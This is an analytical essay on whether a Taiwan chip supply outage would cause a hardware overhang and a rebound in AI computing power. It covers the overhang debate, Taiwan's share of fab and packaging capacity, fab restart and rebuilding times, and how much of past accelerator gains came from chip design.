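# Hardware overhang and the rebound in AI computing power after a Taiwan chip supply disruption

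## What is a hardware overhang, and why does it come up for Taiwan?

A hardware overhang exists when existing computers could support more capable AI than people have built, and developers could close that gap quickly. Writers on AI have used the term since at least 2008 to explain why machine intelligence might arrive suddenly. The idea has since become a common objection to slowing AI down, because researchers who stop for a few years while computers keep getting better may quickly make up the lost ground when they start again.

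Taiwan matters here because its factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips. A war, blockade or natural disaster could stop those factories for months or years, and with them most of the growth in computing power for AI. One argument applies the overhang idea to such an outage. It holds that chip designs and algorithms would keep improving in the meantime, so AI capability would jump suddenly when production returned, cancelling much of the delay. No such outage has happened, so the argument relies on comparisons, mainly with a deliberate pause in AI development, which is a weaker comparison than it looks.

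### Chips, factories and effective compute

Modern AI runs on accelerators, chips specialised for the many simple calculations involved in training and running a neural network. The best known are the graphics processors, or GPUs, of the American company Nvidia. Nvidia designs its chips and sends the designs to a foundry, a contract manufacturer that makes chips on silicon wafers in factories called fabs. The most important foundry is TSMC, whose fabs are mainly on Taiwan's western coast. An essay from the think tank CIRSD quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on how much depends on TSMC: "Basically, there is air—and TSMC." In 2022, the newsletter item *No More GPUs* reported that nearly all advanced AI processors were designed in the United States and most were manufactured in Taiwan. An outage in Taiwan would therefore stop the fabs there, while design work could continue in the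 United States.

The stock of computing power is everything installed, and the flow is what new chips add each year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100s (an older accelerator that analysts use as a unit) by the end of 2025, and that the stock had tripled within the year. This implies that about 13 million of the 20 million were added that year.

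An outage would cut the supply of new chips. Chips already in data centres would keep running, apart from those that break, and the amount of working compute would keep rising for a while as chips already sold were installed. Epoch AI estimates that 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if the lag between sale and use is one quarter, or 12 million if it is two, with several million more sold but not yet in use. But when the stock of compute is tripling every year, a year without new chips leaves it at a third of the size it would otherwise have reached.

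What a developer can do depends on both its hardware and its algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability a model gets from a given amount of computation. The product of the two is called effective compute. If a developer with 100,000 accelerators finds a training method that reaches the same result with a quarter of the computation, its effective compute rises to the equivalent of 400,000 accelerators under the old method. If it then doubles its hardware, the figure is 800,000. The algorithmic factor can be the larger one. *Computing Overhang*, a reference entry on the AI discussion forum LessWrong, cites a report by US presidential advisers on a standard production-planning problem, which computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for the remaining factor of 43,000.

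### From forecast to objection

In *Hard Takeoff*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) described "a subtler sort of hardware overhang" while discussing an AI that improves its own code. Processors ran at two billion cycles a second, while neurons fire perhaps a hundred times a second. People therefore owned "incredibly fast computers we don't know how to use for thinking", and machine thought might advance suddenly once someone found the right software.

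Two years later, Anders Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, summarised a talk with Carl Shulman that turned this into a claim about timing. If hardware is the bottleneck, the first human-level AI will need all the computing power its makers can afford, leaving no spare machines for extra copies, and further progress will have to wait for better chips. If software is the bottleneck, chips will have kept getting cheaper long after they became good enough, so a great many copies can run almost immediately once somebody writes the software. Human-level AI that arrives late is therefore likely to arrive abruptly. Sandberg raised "deliberate slowing of Moore's law" (the steady improvement of chips) as a possible precaution, but doubted that anyone would want it. This complicates the Taiwan argument, because a long chip outage would slow chip progress in roughly the way Sandberg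 suggested for reducing an overhang.

Luke Muehlhauser and Nick Bostrom (2014) described the idea as a "computing overhang" in *Why We Need Friendly AI*. If computing power keeps doubling while the algorithms for general intelligence prove very hard to find, cheap hardware will be plentiful when the software arrives, and AIs could soon outnumber people. Bostrom also used the idea in his book *Superintelligence* to argue for a fast takeoff, meaning a fast transition from AI that can automate AI research to AI far beyond human ability. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* replies that developers with a promising system would already be running it on about as much hardware as they could get, since doing otherwise would mean forgoing profit. This reply has held up well, as Epoch AI expects capital spending on AI to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026.

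*Hardware overhang* (2018), a reference page from the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, uses the term in the same sense. There is an overhang if enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when someone develops the software. If the software comes first, the earliest powerful AI will be expensive and therefore rare.

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Sam Altman argued that it would be safer to reach artificial general intelligence (AI systems "generally smarter than humans", in the words of his company, OpenAI) soon than late. One reason was that short timelines should bring "a slower takeoff due to less of a compute overhang". Readers disagreed about what this meant. One objected that developers were still far from the most they could spend on compute, so an early AGI would arrive with a large overhang. Another took the point to be that, after a ten-year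 break in research, AGI might run on a small cluster or even a laptop.

The argument also fitted badly with what OpenAI did next. *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* argues that if spare chips are the danger, building many more of them adds to it. In a later comment, the same writer put OpenAI's 2025 computing deals at up to $1.5 trillion. Yudkowsky also rejects the argument for haste. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page in the online supplement to his book with Nate Soares, dismisses Altman's version as an excuse. It adds that training a powerful system may take far more computing power than running it, so when training ends, all that hardware becomes free to run copies, however fast the developer got there.

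In debates about pausing AI development, the meaning of "overhang" has shifted from running AI systems towards training them. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* considers a policy that limits how much compute a training run may use. It defines an overhang as how much more capable leading labs could make their systems in a short time if they wanted to and were allowed to, mainly by using more compute for training. This is naturally measured in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. For example, if the law capped training runs at 10<sup>26</sup> operations and a lab had enough chips for 10<sup>28</sup>, the overhang would be two orders of magnitude.

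A rush follows only if the cap ends suddenly and labs can then get back to roughly where they would have been. AI Impacts describes two simplified models of progress after a restriction ends. In one, progress has an underlying curve, and labs catch up to it. In the other, progress resumes at its old rate, so a two-year pause permanently delays everything by two years. The essay says the truth is somewhere between the two, without claiming to know where, but gives reasons to doubt a full catch-up. A very large training run goes better if the lab did one a tenth of the size the year before. Better models also bring in revenue, staff and research tools, which a paused lab would have missed.

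### The argument applied to Taiwan

Forecasters of AI have mostly left Taiwan out of their models, or treated a war there as something that AI itself would provoke. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that China could well act for other reasons first. When the post appeared, traders on the prediction market Manifold gave an invasion a chance of about 22% by the end of 2027, which the post describes as a little high, and about 37% before 2030. The post expects a conflict to slow AI "almost certainly", by cutting access to compute, but it cites estimates of the disruption's length ranging from 20 months to 15 years, and calls for proper modelling. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* points out that China could also destroy the fabs with missiles, without invading, and would have a motive to do so if only the United States had AI of decisive military value.

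Would such an outage buy the world extra years before very powerful AI? The overhang argument is a reason for thinking that it would buy fewer than the calendar suggests. Laid out in steps, it goes like this:

1. Chip companies keep improving their designs while the fabs are down.
2. Researchers keep improving algorithms on the chips they already have.
3. Production returns quickly, in Taiwan or in replacement fabs elsewhere, and the fabs make the new designs.
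4. Developers can put the new chips to use at once.
5. AI capability therefore jumps to somewhere near the level it would have reached without the outage.

The first four steps are separate claims, and each can fail without the others. If engineers cannot get far on a new design without a working fab to try it in, restored factories will start by making the old chips. If production takes years to build up, the same gain in computing power will come gradually, and people will be able to anticipate it. If there is no electricity for the new chips, they will go unused.

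Better algorithms contribute less to a jump than one might expect. Effective compute is the product of physical compute and algorithmic efficiency, so most algorithmic improvements work immediately on the chips already installed. Developers would use those gains during the outage, and AI would keep improving throughout it. Scale-dependent improvements, whose benefit grows with the amount of compute, could still add to a jump when the outage ends. It is also uncertain how fast researchers could keep finding improvements of either kind, since they need computing power for their experiments, as Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* notes.

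The idea that restored fabs could switch to the newest designs has better support. Steve Newman's essay in Second Thoughts, *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), uses it to explain the boom after ChatGPT's release in 2022. The chip industry was then making close to 100 million GPUs a year, mostly for video games. Fabs switch easily between designs, so manufacturers could move capacity to AI very fast. Newman calls this an overhang too, but of manufacturing capacity, and expects it to run out. He reports a forecast that AI will take most of the world's memory chip production in 2026 and 69% in 2027, and a common expectation that it will also use most advanced chipmaking capacity by 2030. If so, the later an outage comes, the less production for phones and games there will be to convert to AI afterwards.

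The conclusion in step 5 also conflates a weak claim, that computing power would grow faster after the outage than before it, with a strong one, that it would return to its old path. A few months of unusually fast growth would count as a rebound but might recover only a small part of the growth lost over two years.

### What piles up in a pause and in an outage

Proposals to pause AI development usually restrict what developers may train but let fabs keep making chips. For example, if governments had banned larger training runs for two years from late 2025 while the stock of chips kept tripling annually, it would have grown from 20 million H100-equivalents to 180 million. Owners would have rented out most of these chips or used them to serve customers, but they could have moved many of them to training as soon as the ban ended. The overhang would have been about one order of magnitude on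 the first day.

If an outage of the same length replaced the ban, the stock would grow slightly as the last deliveries went into service, then stay flat. When the fabs reopened, there would still be roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, all already in use, so the overhang in available hardware would be about zero. Compute also would not get cheaper during an outage, whereas the usual worry about pauses is that it "will keep getting cheaper regardless of whether we pause frontier AI", as a reader commented on the AI Impacts blog.

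AI Impacts makes the same distinction, saying that overhang "clearly doesn't apply" to some ways of slowing AI, such as raising the cost of compute. A Taiwan outage would raise that cost to an extreme, but only temporarily. The essay mentions in passing that a rapid fall in the cost of compute could let labs scale up quickly, but sets this aside because its subject is labs that stop and restart. Restoring Taiwan's chip production would cause such a fall. The pause argument therefore does not carry over to Taiwan. A rebound is still possible, but it would depend instead on how fast new chips arrive once the fabs are working.

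Designs, knowledge, money and data centre space could accumulate during an outage, but they would not add computing power until fabs made the chips. Chip companies would have newer designs, and researchers would know more about how to train models. Developers might have unspent money for chips, if a war had not ruined their revenues and driven away their investors. Finished data centres with power connected might also stand partly empty, which would save significant time once chips arrived. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computing, said in May 2025 that about three months passed between the delivery of hardware and the first income from it, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks, according to Epoch AI.

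The difference is sharper in 2026 because AI developers already have no surplus chips. Newman, in Second Thoughts, writes that the stock of AI compute doubles every seven months but still falls behind demand, mainly because AI agents now work for minutes or hours on a single request. Providers, Anthropic above all, have tightened usage limits or begun to charge by use. Rents for four-year-old H100s had been falling but then began to rise sharply, although the industry had expected to replace such chips after three to five years. Epoch AI reports that the price of an hour of GPU time rose about 30% in the first months of the year. Leading labs told Albergotti (2026), in *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation*, that they feared they had bought too little compute, only a few months after talk of a bubble. If an outage began in this market, nearly every usable chip would already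 be in use.

If a disruption stopped sales of new chips, the leading AI labs could still try to get more compute by outbidding other users for existing chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta together probably had less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest went to recommendation feeds, smaller developers' models and other uses. The labs' compute could therefore grow during an outage even if the world's total stayed flat. For example, labs with a 40% share could grow their compute to at most 2.5 times its original size, which is less than one ordinary year's growth, and they could not repeat that gain once the fabs resumed production.

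## How much AI chip production would stop, and how fast could it return?

Making an AI accelerator takes three main stages. A fab makes the logic chips, which do the calculating. A packaging plant then joins those chips to stacks of fast memory, so closely that they work as one processor, using a method TSMC calls CoWoS. Assemblers then build the finished processors into servers. Fabs in the United States have begun to make some of the logic chips, but most advanced packaging was still done in Taiwan in late 2026. An outage there would therefore stop the production of more AI chips than one would estimate from the usual wafer production figures.

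### Taiwan's share of each stage

Published estimates of how much advanced logic chip production depends on Taiwan or TSMC range from 62% to over 90%, mainly because they measure different things. Bloomberg Economics estimates that losing Taiwan would remove 62% of the world's supply of cutting-edge logic chips. That figure is Taiwan's share of factory capacity in 2024, and the worldwide total presumably includes the fabs where Intel makes PC processors and Samsung makes phone chips. Semafor reports that TSMC makes over 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, but this company-wide figure includes its output in Arizona. The Taipei Times (2021) gave 92% for Taiwan itself, before the Arizona fabs opened. The meaning of "most advanced" also changes over time. Chipmakers label each generation of their manufacturing in nanometres, with lower numbers for newer generations, and TSMC has fewer rivals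 at 3 nanometres than at 7 or 10.

None of these figures is specific to AI accelerators, and Taiwan's share of those is probably closer to 90% than 62%. Intel's and Samsung's fabs count towards the world's capacity, but the leading AI chip designers mostly use TSMC. SEMIVISION, an industry newsletter, expects about 90% of Nvidia's products to still be made in Taiwan even if some production moves to Arizona.

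Packaging is even more concentrated. TechSpot explains that when TSMC's Arizona fab produced its first wafer of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the chips had to go to Taiwan to be finished. According to TweakTown's *NVIDIA to send Arizona Blackwell chips back to Taiwan for final assembly*, CoWoS packaging was then available only in Taiwan, with a US plant expected by 2027 or 2028. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC, Amkor sign 10-year deal to boost advanced chip packaging in U.S* (2026) reports that TSMC has since signed a ten-year agreement with the American packaging company Amkor to expand capacity in the United States. Until that US capacity opens, an outage in Taiwan would also prevent most of Arizona's AI chips from being finished.

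The last stage, server assembly, is harder to quantify. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* reports that Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform relies on 150 partners in Taiwan. AMD's rival system, Helios, depends on Taiwanese companies for packaging and for building the servers. But many of Taiwan's server makers also have factories in other countries, and server assembly is much easier to move than chipmaking, so assembly alone would probably not hold up production for long.

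### What factories elsewhere could make

TSMC's site in Arizona is the most important alternative. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that the first fab was increasing production of 4-nanometre chips and contributing to profits by July 2026. TSMC planned to start installing equipment in the second fab in the last quarter of 2026 and in the third in September 2027. *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Phase in $265 Billion Expansion* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the third quarter of 2027 as the target for the first 3-nanometre chips. TSMC began building a fifth fab on December 4, 2026. It plans 12 fabs at the site, at least two of them for packaging, according to *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure* (Deutscher, 2026).

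The quality of the chips made in Arizona seems fine. Wang and Kuo report in *Packaging and testing cluster expected to emerge as TSMC Arizona GigaFab expands* that TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, described key metrics there as approaching those of its advanced fabs in Taiwan. Volume is the problem, because most of the planned fabs don't exist yet. Wei expects Arizona to hold about 30% of TSMC's capacity at 2 nanometres and beyond once the site is complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to build 30% of its 2nm and more advanced chips*. Arizona also makes chips for phones and PCs, and AI companies could bid for some of that capacity in an emergency. Deutscher reports that Arizona's output of Apple chips was due to pass 100 million by the end of 2026.

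Samsung and Intel could replace less of the lost production than their size suggests. Samsung is spending about $45 billion on two factories in Texas, with Tesla as the first major customer, and Intel is expanding in Arizona. Nvidia has agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel and work with it on AI chips. Both manufacturers have their own advanced packaging, so chips designed for their fabs need not pass through Taiwan. But Stratechery notes that getting a chip to work on another company's process takes years, so Nvidia could not simply send them its existing designs. TechSpot expects the projects under way to raise American capacity by about half by 2030, but the country would still produce only about 10% of the world's chips.

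Chinese companies also make AI chips, and *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* expects a war to disrupt their fabs less than Taiwan's, though it considers Chinese production uncompetitive for now. Outside China, the damage could extend beyond Taiwan's own chips, because factories elsewhere use Taiwanese materials and packaging. Bloomberg Economics therefore assumes that output of advanced electronics such as smartphones would fall by 60% in a blockade, and that in a war it would fall by 75% outside China.

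An outage would hurt AI accelerator production more than smartphone production because so much accelerator packaging is done in Taiwan. As a rough estimate, an outage that began in late 2026 would stop at least 90% of accelerator production outside China. If Arizona reaches 30% of TSMC's most advanced capacity and can package its own chips, the loss would be closer to 70%.

### How long a restart takes

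To restart, a fab first needs steady power, then gases and chemicals. Engineers inspect and recalibrate the machines and run test wafers through them before production wafers. According to *Why chip fabs can't afford to stop* (Singal, 2026), production wafers go through as many as 1,000 steps over several months, and a power failure often ruins those that are partway through. The chips must then be packaged, tested and approved by the customer. A fab that loses its unfinished wafers may therefore deliver nothing for months after its machines are running again.

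The times below are illustrative, based on past recoveries and typical construction times. They run from the day a blockade ends, or from the day repair or rebuilding can start. They include assumed times of three months for wafer processing and one to two months for packaging, testing and approval.

| State of Taiwan's fabs | First new accelerators | Return to the old rate of production |
|---|---|---|
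| Intact after a blockade | 4–7 months | 6–12 months |
| Damaged, or without power, materials or staff | 5–12 months | 1–3 years |
| Destroyed | 1–2 years, from fabs already under construction elsewhere | 5–10 years |

### A blockade that leaves the fabs intact

Fabs might keep working for the first weeks of a blockade. After shortages during the pandemic and the war in Ukraine, Taiwan's chip companies increased their stocks of key materials and chemicals to last one to three months, according to the Taipei Times (2026). IBS Electronics, a component supplier, cites an estimate that TSMC has enough helium for several months. Electricity is a bigger worry, since Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel. Intel's former chief executive Pat Gelsinger has warned that an energy cut-off could devastate the world economy. Taiwan's economy ministry dismissed the concern (Focus Taiwan, *MOEA says Taiwan supply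 chain resilient amid Gelsinger warning*, 2026).

If fabs kept running while the ports were closed, finished chips would pile up on the island and could ship as soon as the ports reopened. Buyers might then get up to a few months' normal production almost at once. This would be the most sudden increase in supply possible in any of these outages, but it could happen only if the power stayed on.

New production would take longer. Danish Faruqui of the consultancy Fab Economics told Singal that a 3-nanometre fab could need four to six weeks to return to full production after a strike of only seven days, compared with two weeks for an older 28-nanometre fab. Four to six weeks is probably the low end for a blockade lasting months, because machines would sit idle for far longer and every stock of materials would run down. Fabs would restart with whatever materials the first ships brought in. Customers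 should approve the new output fairly quickly, because the same fabs would be making the same chips as before.

### Fabs that are damaged or cut off

TSMC has recovered quickly from recent earthquakes. The Taipei Times (2024) reported that about 80% of its wafer-making equipment was running again the day after a major earthquake in April 2024. The most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print circuits on wafers, were undamaged. After a magnitude 6.4 earthquake in January 2025, Fab 18, which makes 3- and 5-nanometre chips, was back in full operation within two days. The recovery date for Fab 14, which makes older chips, remained uncertain, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Expects Fab 18 Recovery by Jan. 23* (2025).

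Chip plants recovered at different speeds after the earthquake that hit Kumamoto, Japan, on July 28, 2026. TSMC's fab there, which has less than 3% of the company's capacity, was back to normal within a week, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Kumamoto fab back to normal after earthquake* (2026). Sony planned to restart its plant on August 4 and return to full output by the middle of the month, according to TrendForce's *Kumamoto Fab Restart Update* (2026). Renesas began restarting one of its plants on the same day and reached its previous capacity on August 23, according to its *Update 5 (FINAL)* (2026). Other recoveries have taken longer. Singal notes that a Samsung fab in Texas was offline for nearly a month in 2021 after winter storms hit the power grid, and that Renesas needed more than three months to recover from a fire the same year.

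All of these companies could count on working suppliers, staff and, before long, a working grid, and they could bring in help. TrendForce reports that TSMC sent resources to Kumamoto, which is easy when only one small fab is down. A war could disable many fabs at once, and all of them would need the same specialists. Bloomberg Economics thinks that strikes on nearby military targets might unavoidably damage fabs, that cyberattacks could cut their utilities, and that engineers might be reluctant to work during a siege. An expert quoted by Fortune (2023) thought it would be "extraordinarily difficult" to keep the fabs operating without imported materials and maintenance services. Recoveries measured in days show that modern fabs can withstand considerable shaking, but they are a poor guide to how fast production would return after a war.

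If the lithography machines themselves were broken, repairing a fab would be closer to rebuilding it. Epoch AI estimates that equipment from ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced of these machines, takes 12 to 18 months to deliver. With installation and the gradual improvement of yield (the share of chips that work), a major upgrade of an existing fab takes about two years. These times are for normal orders. Dozens of emergency orders at once could take longer, which is why the upper figure is three years.

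Undamaged fabs could also stay shut for political reasons. McCallion (2022) argues in *Semiconductors are not a reason to defend Taiwan* that China could not restart production after an invasion, because the United States and its allies control vital inputs and would cut them off. In that case, the outage would last as long as the embargo.

### Replacing fabs that have been destroyed

Wei, quoted by Stratechery, said it takes two to three years to build a new fab. TSMC planned to invest $52–56 billion in 2026, but Wei expected this to add almost nothing to supply that year and only a little in 2027. Epoch AI estimates four to five years for a cutting-edge fab started from scratch, counting permits and other preparation as well as construction. TSMC's Arizona project fits the longer estimate. TSMC announced it in 2020 and planned to begin production in 2024, but delayed this to 2025 for lack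 of skilled workers (Fortune, 2023). Permits are a particular problem in the United States, which builds fabs more slowly than the rest of the world, according to CSET's *No Permits No Fabs*.

Companies could start with fabs already being built outside Taiwan, however. TSMC had five or six of these in September 2026, according to AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's 20-Fab Boom Strains AI Supply* (2026). A fab can produce its first chips less than a year after workers start installing machines, judging by the schedule for the second Arizona fab. TSMC was also building 13 fabs in Taiwan, and toolmakers could send the machines meant for those to sites abroad. This would speed up early rebuilding if clean rooms were ready for them.

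After that, the supply of equipment would determine how fast production recovered. Supply was already tight in 2026, without a disaster. AsiaAI.FYI reports that TSMC's forecast of the equipment it needed nearly doubled within six months, and DIGITIMES's *Weekly news roundup* (2026) describes shortages that could slow the industry's expansion. Companies with enough money can construct several buildings at once, but they would still have to wait for the equipment to be made.

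Staff may be harder to replace than machines. When TSMC built in Arizona, its experienced engineers in Taiwan kept the older fabs running and helped with the new ones. In a war, some of those engineers might be dead, trapped or unwilling to leave. Staff in Arizona and Japan would have to train thousands of newcomers while running the only TSMC fabs still working. New fabs without enough experienced people would take longer to reach good yields.

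Memory could also hold back recovery. The high-bandwidth memory in accelerators comes mainly from South Korea, so an earthquake or blockade confined to Taiwan would leave most of its production running, and manufacturers might stockpile memory. But Bloomberg Economics assumes that a war would also disrupt ports in South Korea and Japan, and estimates that South Korea's GDP would shrink by 23%. Memory fabs are also sensitive to interruptions. An analyst told Singal that a one-day labour action at Samsung in April 2026 reportedly cut memory production by 18% during the affected shift.

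*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites one estimate that other companies would take 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and another that the world's microprocessor production would stay at "early 2000s levels" for 15 years. In 2021, the Taipei Times cited a Semiconductor Industry Association estimate that replacing Taiwan's foundries would take three years and $350 billion.

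The 20 months seem to describe a technological lead. A rival that had caught up with TSMC's methods would still need enough fabs to use them at scale, so 20 months is at best the time to a first good chip, not to full supply. The three-year estimate covers replacement, but it is from 2021, and Taiwan's foundries have grown since. A single fab also takes about three years to build, so the estimate holds only if companies could build nearly all of them at the same time. The $350 billion is less of an obstacle because, although it equals six or seven years of TSMC's investment at the 2026 rate, AI companies together now spend more than that in a year.

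The 15-year prediction looks too pessimistic, especially about how far production would fall. Bloomberg Economics' figures imply that if Taiwan's output disappeared, the rest of the world would keep about 38% of today's cutting-edge chip capacity and 69% of less advanced capacity. Even most of the less advanced capacity is well beyond what existed in the early 2000s. Production could fall to the early-2000s level only if losing Taiwanese materials and parts also stopped most fabs elsewhere. Bloomberg Economics allows for such effects and still estimates that a quarter of advanced electronics production outside China would survive a war.

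The predicted 15 years is harder to rule out. The prediction dates from 2022, before the Arizona fabs had made any chips. TSMC has since shown that it can get good results abroad within about five years, but it had Taiwan's help. The US-Taiwan Business Council's *U.S., Taiwan, and Semiconductors* calls it nearly impossible to replace Taiwan's chips even over several years. Five to ten years seems a reasonable range for regaining the old volume, with 15 possible if most of the engineers were lost or if the war also damaged Japan's and South Korea's chip industries. Even at the old volume, AI companies would have far fewer chips than they would have wanted by then.

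### From finished chips to working data centres

New chips also need data centres to run in, and Epoch AI argues that these take roughly a year longer to build for every tenfold increase in compute, because larger increases require slower kinds of work. A developer can rent a few thousand GPUs almost immediately, but buying tens of thousands takes about half a year. A new data centre takes one to two years, and a very large one with its own power plant takes two to three. Larger increases than that require chipmakers to upgrade or build fabs.

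These delays accumulate as a company grows. OpenAI had more than $15 billion in computing power when Epoch AI made its estimate, and that amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI expects longer lead times to delay this until around 2035. Investors add to the delay because they want to see what one expansion earns before they fund the next.

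The estimate is rough. Epoch AI says the added delay could be as short as four months per tenfold increase, and notes that xAI built its first Colossus data centre, for over 100,000 GPUs, in 122 days. Power had not been much of a constraint on chips by early 2026 either. Wei, again quoted by Stratechery, said that cloud companies had started planning their power supply five or six years earlier, and that their bottleneck was TSMC's silicon.

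After a short outage, data centres would therefore probably not be the main problem, since some would be ready. A long outage would be worse, because companies might cancel projects and give up their places in the queue for power equipment. They could restart the projects while the fabs were still recovering, so the two delays would partly overlap. But if the stock of compute would otherwise have tripled each year, developers who wanted to make up two missed years of growth at once would need about nine times as much compute as before. Under Epoch AI's rule, an expansion of that size would take almost a year longer than one at the old scale, even if every chip were ready on the first day.

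The supply of AI chips would therefore probably recover gradually. Production would take months to build up if the fabs survived and years if they did not, and even at the old rate it would only add chips month by month. The exception is a blockade that left the fabs intact and powered, which could end with one large delivery of stranded chips.

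## Would chip designs keep improving without Taiwan's factories?

Chip designers could keep working through an outage in Taiwan, and their designs would probably improve every year. Progress would be slower than it is now, because TSMC would stop introducing finer manufacturing processes and engineers would have few chances to find out whether new designs work. A reasonable guess is that each year of design work would increase the computing power per wafer by 10% to 40%, far less than the gain assumed in some versions of the overhang argument.

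### How a new accelerator comes about

Designing a new GPU takes about 3,000 person-years, according to a lecture by Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026). Most of that work happens on computers rather than in fabs.

| Step | What engineers do | Is a working fab needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Choose the arithmetic units, memory and number formats, and model the chip's speed | No |
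| Circuit design | Write the logic as code and turn it into a layout of transistors and wires | No, but they need the foundry's rules and measurements for its process |
| Simulation | Run the design in software to find faults | No |
| Test chips | Make small samples of new circuits and measure them | Yes, for a few wafers |
| First full chips | Send the finished design to the fab (the "tape-out") and test what comes back | Yes |
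| Correction | Fix the faults and make the chip again | Yes, for each new version |
| Volume production | Make the chip in quantity and raise the yield | Yes |

The steps overlap, and test chips often come early. They can also be tiny. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) describes a 0.153-square-millimetre chip that Nvidia used to test 4-bit arithmetic on TSMC's 5-nanometre process. Each of the two main dies in a current Nvidia GPU measures about 800 square millimetres. A single fab outside Taiwan could therefore make test chips for many companies if it ran the right process.

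Full chips are harder to improve without factories. Simulation takes up about half of a typical project, according to Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study*, a survey of 604 people in the industry, but it still misses many faults. Only 5% of those working on custom chips told Siemens EDA that their first manufactured version was good enough for production, down from 14.4% in 2024. The historical figure was around 30%, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*. Siemens sells software for finding such faults, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, but the fall is steep. If companies spent two years designing chips that nobody could make, most of those designs would probably contain faults that only manufacturing would reveal.

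Going from tape-out to mass production takes most of a year even when things go well. Nvidia's chief executive said in August 2025 that six chips for the Rubin platform had taped out (TweakTown, *NVIDIA CEO says Rubin GPU is the company's 'most advanced' AI architecture*). The chips were back in Nvidia's laboratories for testing in January 2026, according to the hardware news site Wccftech. TrendForce (2026) reported that Rubin was moving into mass production by April.

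### How much of past progress came from design

In a 2023 talk, Dally broke down a roughly thousandfold gain in the speed of Nvidia's chips over ten years into the factors behind it. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) extended the breakdown to Blackwell, the generation before Rubin, and the 2026 lecture used the same factors.

| Source of the gain | 2012 to the H100 | 2012 to Blackwell |
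|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16× | 32× |
| More complex instructions | 12.5× | 12.5× |
| Finer manufacturing processes | 2.5× | 3× |
| Skipping zeros (sparsity) | 2× | 2× |
| Two dies in one GPU | – | 2× |
| Product of the factors | 1,000× | 4,800× |
| Rise in Nvidia's quoted peak speed | 1,015× | 5,076× |

The two biggest factors in the improvement of Nvidia's AI chips since 2012 were design changes. The first was a move to shorter numbers, from 32 bits in 2012 to as few as 4 in Blackwell. Halving the length of the numbers cuts the energy for a multiplication to about a quarter, because the circuit has to combine every bit of one number with every bit of the other. The second was the addition of instructions that multiply small matrices in one go. The older chips used about 20 times as much energy to fetch and decode an instruction as to do the calculation itself, and that overhead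 is now about 11%.

I think the table's factor for processes, only 3 in about 5,000, is too low, or at least depends on an unusual way of counting. It makes design look almost independent of the fabs.

Dally measured the contribution of manufacturing processes by performance per watt, and that of shorter numbers by the energy they save. But *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) reports that halving the length of the numbers has usually only doubled the speed of real chips. Going from 32 bits to 4 would then explain a factor of 8, not 32. Much of the remaining factor of 4 probably came from extra circuits that finer processes made room for. If so, processes contributed up to a 12-fold gain, or about 23% a year, although design still accounted for most of the improvement.

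The big design gains are also hard to repeat. Removing the last 11% of instruction overhead would achieve little, and number formats have few bits left to cut. In the 2026 lecture, Dally said that going below 4 bits would be harder than the earlier steps, but he still saw room for "a bunch of doublings". The 2024 talk forecast another tenfold gain in efficiency from better number formats, sparsity and data movement, without giving a date. Spread over ten years, that would be 26% a year.

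Blackwell offers a more direct test, because Nvidia improved the design without moving to a new process generation. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, notes that TSMC makes Blackwell on a version of its 5-nanometre process, the same family it used for the H100 two years earlier. At 8 bits, Blackwell's B200 is 2.5 times as fast as the H100, but it has two large dies instead of one, so each die gained only 25% in two years, or 12% a year. Comparing the B200's 4-bit speed with the H100's 8-bit speed gives a gain per die of 150%, or 58% a year, but this higher rate applies only to work that tolerates 4-bit numbers. These rates, and those for Rubin below, are illustrations calculated from Nvidia's quoted peak speeds.

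Nvidia did change process for Rubin, moving to TSMC's 3 nanometres. Rubin has 336 billion transistors to Blackwell's 208 billion, according to Tech Briefs' *CES 2026* (2026). HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026) gives the size of its two dies as around 800 square millimetres each, about as large as a fab can make. Blackwell's dies were also about that large, so the new process fitted about 1.6 times as many transistors into a similar area. Rubin's 4-bit training speed is 3.5 times Blackwell's, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. Dividing out the increase in transistors leaves a factor of about 2.2, or 47% a year, for everything else.

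Some of that came from design. For example, Nvidia moved the circuits for outside connections onto separate tiles, which freed space on the main dies for computing, according to the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. But a finer process also lets transistors switch faster or use less power, so 47% is an upper limit for design. Dean forecast that Rubin's 16-bit speed would gain a factor of 1.7 from the process, 1.2 from larger dies and only 1.1 from other improvements, which leaves much less for design.

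### What designers could still do

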